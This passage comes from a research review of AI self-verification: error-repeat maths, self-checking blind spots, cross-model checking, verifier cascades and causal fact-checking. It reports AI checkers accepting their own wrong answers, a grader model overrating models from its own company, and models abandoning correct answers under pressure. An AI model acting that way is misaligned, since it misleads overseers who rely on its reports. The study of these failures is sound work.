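Of all the results, a share e × c are wrong and match, and a share (1 − e) × a are right and match. The risk that a matching result is wrong is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

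P(wrong | match) = e·c ÷ (e·c + (1 − e)·a)

Of 1,000 facts with e = 0.1 and a = 0.9, 900 are right, and 810 of those match. If c = 0.01, one of the 100 wrong facts also matches, so the risk that a matching fact is wrong is 1 in 811, or 0.1%. If c = 0.79, 79 wrong facts match and the risk is 79 in 889, or 8.9%, only slightly below the original 10%.

| Chance of repeating a wrong result (c) | Risk of error after a match | Risk of error after a mismatch |
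|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 0.79 | 8.9% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, c equals a, so the model repeats wrong results as reliably as right ones and the check reveals nothing.

If errors are independent, the value for an open question might be 0.01. If the second attempt is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the draft says, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, it will repeat a particular wrong answer 1% of the time. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so an attempt with the same error rate would repeat it 10% of the time. This is another advantage of open questions. The formula also assumes that the comparison makes no mistakes.

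### What a new prompt can fix

Hiding the draft, or who wrote it, does help with the blind spot that models have for their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* measured it by planting the same error in two places. In the simplest example, the error is that 1 + 1 = 3. A model may correct this when it appears in the user's message but leave it alone when it appears in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy:

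blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, close to the 64.5% average for models without special training in reasoning. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The blind spot seems to come from training. Ordinary training examples rarely include self-correction, while examples written by reasoning models often do. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often fix the error but didn't do so without the cue.

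Planted errors are often easy to recognise, though. When the researcher took real errors from models' mathematics and factual answers and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have had the knowledge to correct more and missed those errors anyway. Still, the result suggests that changing the apparent author exposes only a small part of a model's real errors.

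### Solving the problem again

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their mistakes on medical images. They tested six small open models that can read images and text on five sets of questions, such as which organ a scan shows or what disease is visible. In one large sample, the models answered only about 41% of the questions correctly.

In the first test, each model received the image, the question and its own answer in a new prompt, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

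A lenient checker accepts many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To test whether models were especially lenient towards their own wrong answers, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They collected 122,364 judgements and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had written it. At those odds ratios, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

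Part of this could be a general preference for familiar wording. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers too. But the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), so familiar wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

In the next test, the models re-solved problems they had answered wrongly, using only the image and question, with their first answer hidden. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. The value c = 0.79 in the table above comes from this result, though c may be somewhat lower if a compatible answer doesn't count as a match. In a related count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% became right on the second attempt.

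Solving the problem again was a worse check than judging the answer directly. Jin and colleagues accepted an answer if the new attempt agreed with it, which let through 83% to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Direct judgement let through 68% to 76%. The published averages imply that e was about 0.59, c about 0.90 and a about 0.95. With these values, a match lowers the risk of error only from 59% to 58%.

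### A question that separates two answers

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, MirageCheck, that uses a second answer to decide what to look for in the image, instead of treating agreement as evidence. The model applies it only to answers it has already accepted.

| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | The image and the question | Gives a rival answer |
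| Contrast | Both answers, but not the image | Writes a neutral question that would tell them apart |
| Measure | The image and the neutral question, but neither answer | Records what the image shows |
| Bind | The recorded observation and both answers, in random order | Picks the answer that the observation supports |

Suppose the model first says that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and the rival answer is a collapsed lung. A useful question is whether there is air between the lung and the chest wall. The model keeps its original answer if the observation supports pneumonia and withdraws it if the observation supports a collapsed lung.

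MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 39.5% and raised balanced accuracy from about 55% to 61%. These figures imply that it also doubled the share of right answers rejected, from about 19% to 38%. On one dataset, rejecting the same number of answers at random slightly lowered balanced accuracy, so the improvement there didn't come just from being stricter. On the two datasets with full records, MirageCheck used about nine model calls per answer.

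Another experiment supports asking a targeted question. Jin and colleagues asked five models to check statements about whether a box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information and in 57% when the prompt supplied the coordinate that settled the question. When it supplied the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, they were correct in only 44%. These models often failed to use the decisive coordinate even when the prompt supplied it, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

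Chain-of-Verification's question about when Texas seceded from Mexico fails this kind of test because the answer is the same whether the draft gives the right or wrong year for the annexation.

Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers. In each of five rounds, the model checked its current answer, then answered again after receiving the verdict and explanation.

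| After five rounds | Direct judgement | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (41.2% at the start) | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Initially wrong answers with at least one false acceptance | 87.7% | 42.7% |

With direct judgement, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers became right, depending on the dataset. MirageCheck prevented the loss of accuracy but brought almost no gain. One model, MedGemma, had more false acceptances with MirageCheck on three of the five datasets.

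### From medical images to text

Medical images are probably a harder case than most text. Jin and colleagues compared five models and found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The models were also small and answered most of the medical questions incorrectly.

A second look at an image also repeats much of the original task, because the model has to interpret the same details again. With text, a verification question can ask about a fact in a different way, such as where a politician was born instead of which politicians were born in a city.

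Text models repeat their mistakes at widely varying rates, as Darshan and colleagues found with trivia questions. The medical results show that hiding an answer doesn't guarantee independent errors, but the 79% figure shouldn't be applied to text. Estimating the chance of a repeated error requires testing the particular model and subject.

### Asking a different model

A different model might not share the first one's mistakes. Miao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 use SelfCheck on GPT-4's solutions. The accuracy of the selected answers was 88.1% on GSM8K and 81.2% on MathQA, slightly higher than when GPT-4 checked its own work (86.9% and 80.9%). On the harder MATH problems, accuracy was higher when GPT-4 checked its own work (51.3%) than when GPT-3.5 did the checking (48.9%).

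A weaker checker may sometimes help because it makes different mistakes, but the evidence is slight. GPT-3.5's advantage was about six questions out of 500 on GSM8K and one or two out of 500 on MathQA. On MATH, its weaker mathematical ability probably mattered more than any difference in its mistakes.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often the two models chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

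| Leaderboard | Number of models | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. A stronger checker may therefore catch more errors overall but still share many of the ones it misses.

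Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. Then c is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With e = 0.1 and a = 0.9, the match formula gives a risk of 3.6% after a match. If the second model chose among three wrong options at random, the risk would be 2.0%. Both risks are much lower than the 8.9% for a model that repeats 79% of its own errors.

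Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often models make the same mistakes on open questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and every model gets the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two models look wrong together when both are right.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

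Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested cross-model checking on longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude and three other models then reviewed them. Claude's reviews had an average F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, so starting a new session made little difference. The new session also left out the original request, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which wasn't significantly better than Claude in a new session.

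One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, so much of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 texts where GPT-5.4 completed both reviews, its two reviews together found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference.

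The two models' reviews also overlapped more than independent reviews would. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 errors in common. Independent reviews would have had about 24 in common. Two reviews by the same model overlapped even more. On average, 52% to 62% of the errors found by at least one of the two reviews were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

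One researcher ran this small experiment and scored it with an automatic program that nobody checked by hand. The comparison of pairs also used the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

### Why more checks help less and less

Passing several checks is less reassuring if they all miss the same errors. Suppose a check passes 30% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing each time, about 0.2% will pass five checks. But if 30% of wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, 30% will still pass all five.

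Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens between these extremes. In the notation used above, and assuming that right answers always pass, the risk after k checks is:

P(wrong | k passes) = e·m ÷ (e·m + 1 − e)

Here m is the share of wrong answers that pass all k checks. With one check, m equals c, and the formula becomes the match formula with a = 1. Han gives an example in which half of all answers start out wrong, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

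| Checks passed | Risk of error if checks are independent | Risk of error with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Each added check helps less because the earlier ones remove the errors that are easiest to catch. In this example, the first check passes 30% of the wrong answers, the second passes 51% of those that remain, and the tenth passes 86% of those that reach it.

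If some errors always pass, more checks can't reduce the risk below a certain level. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the checker never catches a fifth of those. Even with unlimited checks, 2.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Extra checks can also do harm if they sometimes reject right answers. Han gives an example in which a check passes right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones on average. A few checks improve the results, but many make them worse. This happens when more wrong answers than right ones pass almost every time, so that after many checks most of the remaining answers are wrong.

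Majority votes have a similar limit. In a simulation in *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy by 11 percentage points when the errors were independent, but did not raise it when all five shared the same errors.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the table illustrates the effect but doesn't predict the risk for a real system. The 64.5% that Han cites from *Self-Correction Bench* is a relative loss of accuracy measured on planted errors, but Han describes it as the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking.

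According to Han, two verdicts on each of a set of known errors are enough to estimate the correlation, provided the errors are the model's own and not planted. If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the type of model or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks. In a chemistry study by Polat and colleagues, for example, a check against databases corrected far more of the wrong molecular formulas than Chain-of-Verification did.

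## Causal claims: what checking the pieces misses

A system that splits a sentence into one claim per event doesn't check whether one event caused the other. "The United States annexed Texas in 1845, which led to war with Mexico in 1846" is a common view among historians, while "Florida became a US state in 1845, which led to war with Mexico in 1846" is absurd. The system can't tell them apart, because every event in both sentences happened.

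| Part | Texas sentence | Florida sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First event | The United States annexed Texas in 1845 (true) | Florida became a US state in 1845 (true) |
| Second event | War with Mexico began in 1846 (true) | War with Mexico began in 1846 (true) |
| "which led to" | Not tested | Not tested |

Both sentences score 100%. Extra checks or a more independent checker wouldn't help, because the mistake isn't in any of the claims on the list.

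### Which question tests the link?

Chain-of-Verification could catch the Florida mistake if the model wrote a verification question about the link. The model could ask several such questions, each testing something different.

| Question | What the answer can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| When did each event happen? | That the link is false, if the supposed effect came first | That the earlier event caused the later one |
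| Why did the war begin? | Whether the model names the annexation without a hint | That a cause missing from the answer played no part |
| Would the war have happened without the annexation? | Whether the annexation made a difference | Which of the many necessary conditions count as causes |
| How did the annexation lead to the war? | Smaller steps that can be checked | That there is a link at all, since the question assumes one |

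Both sentences pass the check on dates. Asking why the war began is better, because the answer would probably mention Texas but not Florida. But that answer is hard to compare with the draft. If the model replies that the war began over a disputed border, a cross-check might report a contradiction, even though the annexation of Texas led to that dispute.

Asking what would have happened without the annexation comes closest to what "led to" means, but this test has two known problems. It can miss a cause, because the annexation could still have caused the actual war even if the United States would otherwise have fought Mexico over California. It can also count too many things as causes. The war couldn't have happened if Mexico had still belonged to Spain, but few people would say that Mexican independence led to it. A search also can't find a record of what would have happened without the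 annexation, only other people's judgements about it.

Asking how one event led to the other breaks the causal link into steps. After the annexation of Texas, the United States and Mexico disputed the border, President Polk sent troops into the disputed area, and Mexican forces attacked them. These steps are easier to check than the original link, but a model might invent similar steps for Florida.

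*CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a test built around such steps. One of its claims is that military crises reduced the purity of the silver in Roman coins. The steps are that the crises caused a financial crisis, Rome responded by issuing more currency, and the coins then contained less silver. The test has 19,596 entries in 6,532 sets of three. In each set, the evidence supports the claim in one entry, refutes it in another and is insufficient in the third.

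When GPT-4 had to choose between "supports" and "refutes", it was right 62.5% of the time with only the starting evidence mixed with irrelevant sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 72.8% when it also received the full chain of steps, but fell to 57.0% when it had to build the chain itself, as a self-checking model would. GPT-4 is an old model. The labels depend on the supplied evidence, so the test measures how well a model follows an argument about causes, not whether it knows what really happened.

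### True facts joined by a false "because"

*LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that fact-checkers miss false links between claims. One of its examples is "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have a smaller mass and rotate slightly more slowly, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it rotates.

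Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,080 long answers containing causal, conditional, temporal and concessive ("although") links. Annotators labelled 5,706 statements with such links, 3,358 of them causal. They judged 78% of the 5,706 statements false, a high share because the researchers had told GPT-4o to include errors. Some of the false statements had a false link, some had a false fact, and some had both.

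SAFE, VeriScore and a similar system called Factcheck-GPT nevertheless gave the answers average scores of 89% to 93%. They identified the link in only 1% to 3% of the statements that had one. In a smaller test on 50 real statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they did better but still missed 48% to 78% of the links.

Xie and colleagues' own system, LoRe-Factcheck, checks the facts and the link separately. It identifies the type of link, searches the web for evidence, and has five models vote on whether the link holds. The facts and the link each count for half the score, so the sentence about Mars scores 50%. The system found 94% of the links in the PolitiFact statements.

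Judging whether the links were true was harder. When LoRe-Factcheck had identified a statement's type correctly, it judged the link correctly for 77.0% of causal statements and 73.7% of statements across all four types. Because 78% of the statements in the full dataset were false, a system that rejected everything would have scored about as well or better. The results show that a checker can learn to notice links, but they are weak evidence that it can tell true links from false ones.

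LoRe-Factcheck also missed causal links that a text only implied. One statement was that ocean acidification had accelerated coral bleaching and that, "meanwhile", reef fish had declined. The annotators read this as a causal claim, but the system treated it as two separate observations.

### True events in a misleading order

A text can imply a false cause without using any causal words. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead if readers infer more than it supports.

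*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman, Amy, who leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked Mike, even though every event in the summary took place.

Their test, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases based on television transcripts and books. Each starts with a correct summary of the source. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary that presented them as happening in the new order. Each case has four versions, each with a different share of event pairs reversed.

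The table gives the area under the ROC curve. DoveScore, the last method, is Zheng and colleagues' own.

| Share of pairs reversed | FActScore's method | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 50.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| 55–65% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| 30–40% | 50.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| 5–15% | 49.7% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Average | 50.5% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

FActScore's method did no better than chance with GPT-4o-mini. When the same model read the whole text, it had the best average of the 17 existing methods tested, but it still often failed to tell correct summaries from shuffled ones.

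DoveScore splits a text into events and descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts. It checks each against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of events that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. S_EO, the order score, is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

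Suppose a rival opens near a café, then the café's sales fall, it cuts prices, and it hires a new manager. A summary swaps the second and third events, so the price cut seems to have reduced sales. Four events make six pairs, and one pair is reversed, so the order score is 5/6. If the summary also correctly states that the café is in Leeds, α is 4/5 and DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.87. FActScore would be 1. The swap reverses the story's main causal relationship but lowers DoveScore by only 0.13.

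On average, DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole text by one percentage point, but it did slightly worse when few pairs were reversed. Its main advantage is that it can show which events are out of order.

The order of events is only a proxy for cause. If the café had hired a new manager because the old one retired, the claim that falling sales led to the hiring would be false, but the events would still be in the right order. The Florida sentence passes for the same reason. Conversely, swapping two unrelated events lowers the score without implying a false cause.

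MontageLie has this limitation because the program shuffled the events at random. Annotators confirmed that almost all of the 200 shuffled summaries they checked differed in meaning from the original, but they didn't test whether each one implied a false cause.

### Conditions and links lost in splitting

Splitting an answer into claims often removes the words that make a claim causal. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from models' answers to 14 prompts. Annotators found that 12.7% of the claims were incomplete, and about half of these lacked a condition. For example, one answer predicted what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped wanting gold jewellery. SAFE extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition. A checker could then search for evidence about the general outlook for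 gold and reach the wrong verdict.

An average of 1.24 temporal and causal links per answer also went missing, compared with 24.5 claims extracted. That is few, but when a user asks why something happened, a missing link may be the main point of the answer.

Liu and colleagues' VeriFact adds a repair stage. Three models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and the system accepts any problem that at least one model reports. Together, they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links that annotators had marked. A model then adds the missing context or writes a new claim that states the link. The repair stage reduced the number of missing links by only 37%.

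Splitting does less harm if the cause, the causal verb and the effect stay together. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence about the gene variant APOE4. Both state that it increases two processes in nerve cells, but one adds that this delays the degeneration of certain neurons, while the other adds that this causes the degeneration. A checker that read the sentences whole accepted both. After splitting, it accepted "APOE4 expression delays GABA degeneration" and rejected the version with "causes". The paper counts this as correct, which is surprising because APOE4 is a well-known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Still, the example shows that the checker responded to the verb once the claim was separated from the rest of the sentence.

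*SoK* found no criterion in the research it surveyed for splitting a claim into atomic claims that ensures the result is true exactly when the original is.

### Rules for causing and preventing

Several methods check the causal link itself. The simplest is to ask a model whether the link holds. *CDF-RAG* (2025) includes a prompt in which the model is given a cause and an effect and asked to judge whether the relationship is valid, whether its direction is right, and how confident it is. This requires no evidence, but the answer is limited by the model's knowledge, and the prompt reveals the claim, as a yes/no question does.

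Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, use rules instead. Their system needs a claim and a piece of evidence that both describe a relation between events. It distinguishes four relations:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cause | One event brings about another |
| Prevent | One event stops another from happening |
| Intend | Someone acts to bring about an effect, whether or not it happens |
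| Enable | A condition helps to make an event possible |

Suppose the claim is that a vaccine prevented infection, and the evidence describes an immune response that blocked the virus. The system extracts the relations "the vaccine causes the immune response" and "the immune response prevents infection". A rule combines them into "the vaccine prevents infection", which supports the claim. If the evidence instead showed that the vaccine caused infection, the system would reject the claim.

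The rules assume that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Rebboud and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed. *Com²* (2025) describes two ways transitivity can fail. In a threshold effect, A doesn't change B enough to cause C. Light rain raises a river slightly, and a rising river can flood a town, but light rain doesn't flood the town. In scene drift, both links hold, but never in the same situation.

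The rules can also give the wrong result when a statement leaves out a condition. In one of Rebboud and colleagues' examples, the claim says that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue over time, and the evidence says that daily low-intensity exercise prevents chronic fatigue. Under the rules, these contradict each other, but both could be true if the claim is about harder exercise.

Rebboud and colleagues found that only 60 of 765 claims had evidence to which their rules should apply, giving 86 pairs of claims and evidence. Their rule-based system had an F1 of 50% on these pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4o mini without the rules, though GPT-4o mini may have seen similar examples in training. The rule-based system often extracted events badly and lacked background knowledge. For example, it had no information that 5G is a form of non-ionising radiation, so it couldn't use evidence that such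 radiation doesn't cause infertility to reject the claim that 5G does. Its advantage is that a user can see which relations led to the verdict.

### Formulas and counterfactual verdicts

*LoCal* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checks complex claims by dividing the work among several agents, which are language models with different roles. One agent splits the claim into facts to verify and questions to answer. Others find evidence and complete these tasks. Two evaluating agents then examine the combined solution.

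LoCal's first evaluator tests whether the solution is logically equivalent to the original claim, which could reveal a missing link. The second tests whether the reasoning still holds when challenged with the opposite verdict. Ma and colleagues call this second test a check of causal consistency, although it doesn't test whether one event caused another. They report that LoCal did significantly better on two datasets than all the methods they compared it with. Those results are for fact-checking in general, so they don't show how well LoCal judges causal claims.

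*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a splitter inspired by LoCal that returns a list of atomic claims, a logical formula connecting them, and a separate list of causal links. The separate list matters because standard logical formulas can't express causation. In ordinary logic, "A and B" and "if A, then B" are both true whenever A and B are true, so the Florida sentence would pass even if its causal claim were false. Listing the causal link identifies it as something to check, but the system still needs evidence to test it.

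### Deriving a causal formula from a graph

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a notation for stating causal claims exactly. P(R | M) is the chance of recovery among people who took a medicine. P(R | do(M)) is the chance of recovery if everyone were made to take it. The two can differ because people who choose to take a medicine may differ from those who don't in ways that affect recovery.

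Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. The medicine has no effect. With or without it, 90% of the mildly ill and 50% of the severely ill recover. But 80% of the mildly ill take it, compared with 20% of the severely ill.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among people who took it | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% | 82% |
| Recovery among people who didn't | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% | 58% |
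| Recovery if everyone took it | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% | 70% |
| Recovery if nobody took it | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% | 70% |

A causal graph shows such a situation with arrows. Here, arrows run from severity to both the medicine and recovery, and another runs from the medicine to recovery because the medicine may affect recovery. The rules of do-calculus determine which formulas are equivalent under a given graph. For this graph, they allow P(R | do(M), S) = P(R | M, S), where S is severity, because patients with the same severity are comparable, but they don't allow P(R | do(M)) = P(R | M), which would equate 70% with 82%.

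*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, which automates this test. Given a causal graph and two formulas, DoVerifier applies the rules one at a time to try to turn one formula into the other. Any derivation it finds is valid for that graph.

DoVerifier can't check whether the graph is right. If someone left out the arrow from severity to the medicine, DoVerifier would accept the false equation above. It also couldn't settle whether the annexation of Texas led to war, because someone would first have to decide whether the graph should include an arrow from the annexation to the war, and that is the question in dispute.

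He and colleagues used DoVerifier to grade answers to CLadder, a test of causal questions based on known graphs. Mistral 7B scored 58% when its formulas had to match the reference exactly and 94% when equivalent formulas also counted. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 57% to 73%. The gains reflect fairer grading of the same answers. The models also supplied the graphs, so a wrong graph could have made a wrong formula look acceptable.

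DoVerifier can also help a model revise its answer. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 73% to 93% after the model received feedback about likely errors in its formulas. But part of this gain may come from just having a second attempt, according to He and colleagues.

The methods differ most in what a user has to provide.

| Method | Input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| CDF-RAG's prompt | A cause and an effect | The model's own judgement of the link |
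| LoRe-Factcheck | A text and access to web search | Whether most of five models accept the link, given the evidence |
| Causal rules | A claim and evidence, each with a relation between events | Whether the relations agree |
| LoCal | A claim and a source of evidence | Whether the solution matches the claim and survives a challenge |
| DoVerifier | A causal graph and two formulas | Whether one formula follows from the other |

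### How well models judge causes

When a model answers a causal question from memory, the answer can't be more reliable than the model's causal judgement. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested this judgement on 454 short scenarios written to include common traps, such as a hidden factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect.

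In 304 scenarios, the models judged whether someone's reasoning about the effect of an action was sound. Chang then challenged every answer, right or wrong, by telling the model to think again.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
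| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

The first answers were mostly good, but four of the five models did worse after the challenge. Factored answering avoids this pressure because the prompt contains no hint that an earlier answer was wrong. This may help with causal claims, although Chang didn't test Chain-of-Verification.

Models can also reject too many valid causal claims. When Chang asked models whether an association was causal, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid causal conclusions, so as a checker it would delete many true causal claims. GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid conclusions and rejected all the invalid ones.

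Questions about what would have happened otherwise gave the least clear results. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time on 100 such questions, meaning that the answer depended on missing information. Sometimes this is the right answer, but it doesn't provide a definite claim to check against the draft. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because Chang classifies only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging and 59.5% as correct.

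Newer models may well do better. Some leading models already score close to the maximum on CLadder, according to He and colleagues, but its problems involve only a few variables. According to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), other tests of causal judgement draw mainly on news, Wikipedia and questions written for the tests, so they may not reflect practical tasks such as interpreting medical records. A model may also score well by recognising familiar wording. *CausalFlip* (2026) is designed to expose this by pairing similar questions that have opposite answers because the underlying causes differ.

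### Comparing factual and causal claims

No published study appears to have run Chain-of-Verification or SelfCheck on matched factual and causal claims. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of claims comes from other fact-checking systems, and the rest of the argument is inference.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Splitting an answer can drop causal links and conditions | Measured with SAFE |
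| Systems that check facts separately pass false links between true facts | Measured with SAFE, VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT |
| Checking facts separately fails to detect events in the wrong order | Measured with FActScore's method |
| Chain-of-Verification misses more causal errors than factual ones | Inferred |
| SelfCheck has trouble comparing two causal explanations | Inferred |
| Hiding the draft helps less with causal claims | Unknown |

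The inference that Chain-of-Verification can miss causal errors is strongest at the planning stage, when the model writes its verification questions. Pairing each fact with one question, as in the biography tests, encourages the model to ask about events and dates. If it writes no question about the causal link between events, that link goes unchecked, however well the model can judge causes.

Once a verification question covers the link, a causal claim isn't necessarily harder to check than a factual one. Training text probably contains many explanations of why the Mexican-American War began, whereas a little-known person's birthday may appear in it only once. A false link is also easy to remove. Changing "which led to" to "and" makes the Florida sentence true, but it removes the explanation that a user may have asked for.

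A direct test could use three versions of each sentence: one correct, one with a wrong date, and one with a false causal link, as in the Florida example. Researchers could count how often the model writes a verification question about each error, how often it answers that question correctly, and how often it corrects the draft. Comparing the three rates would show whether causal errors survive because the model writes no question about them, answers the question wrongly, or fails to correct the draft.
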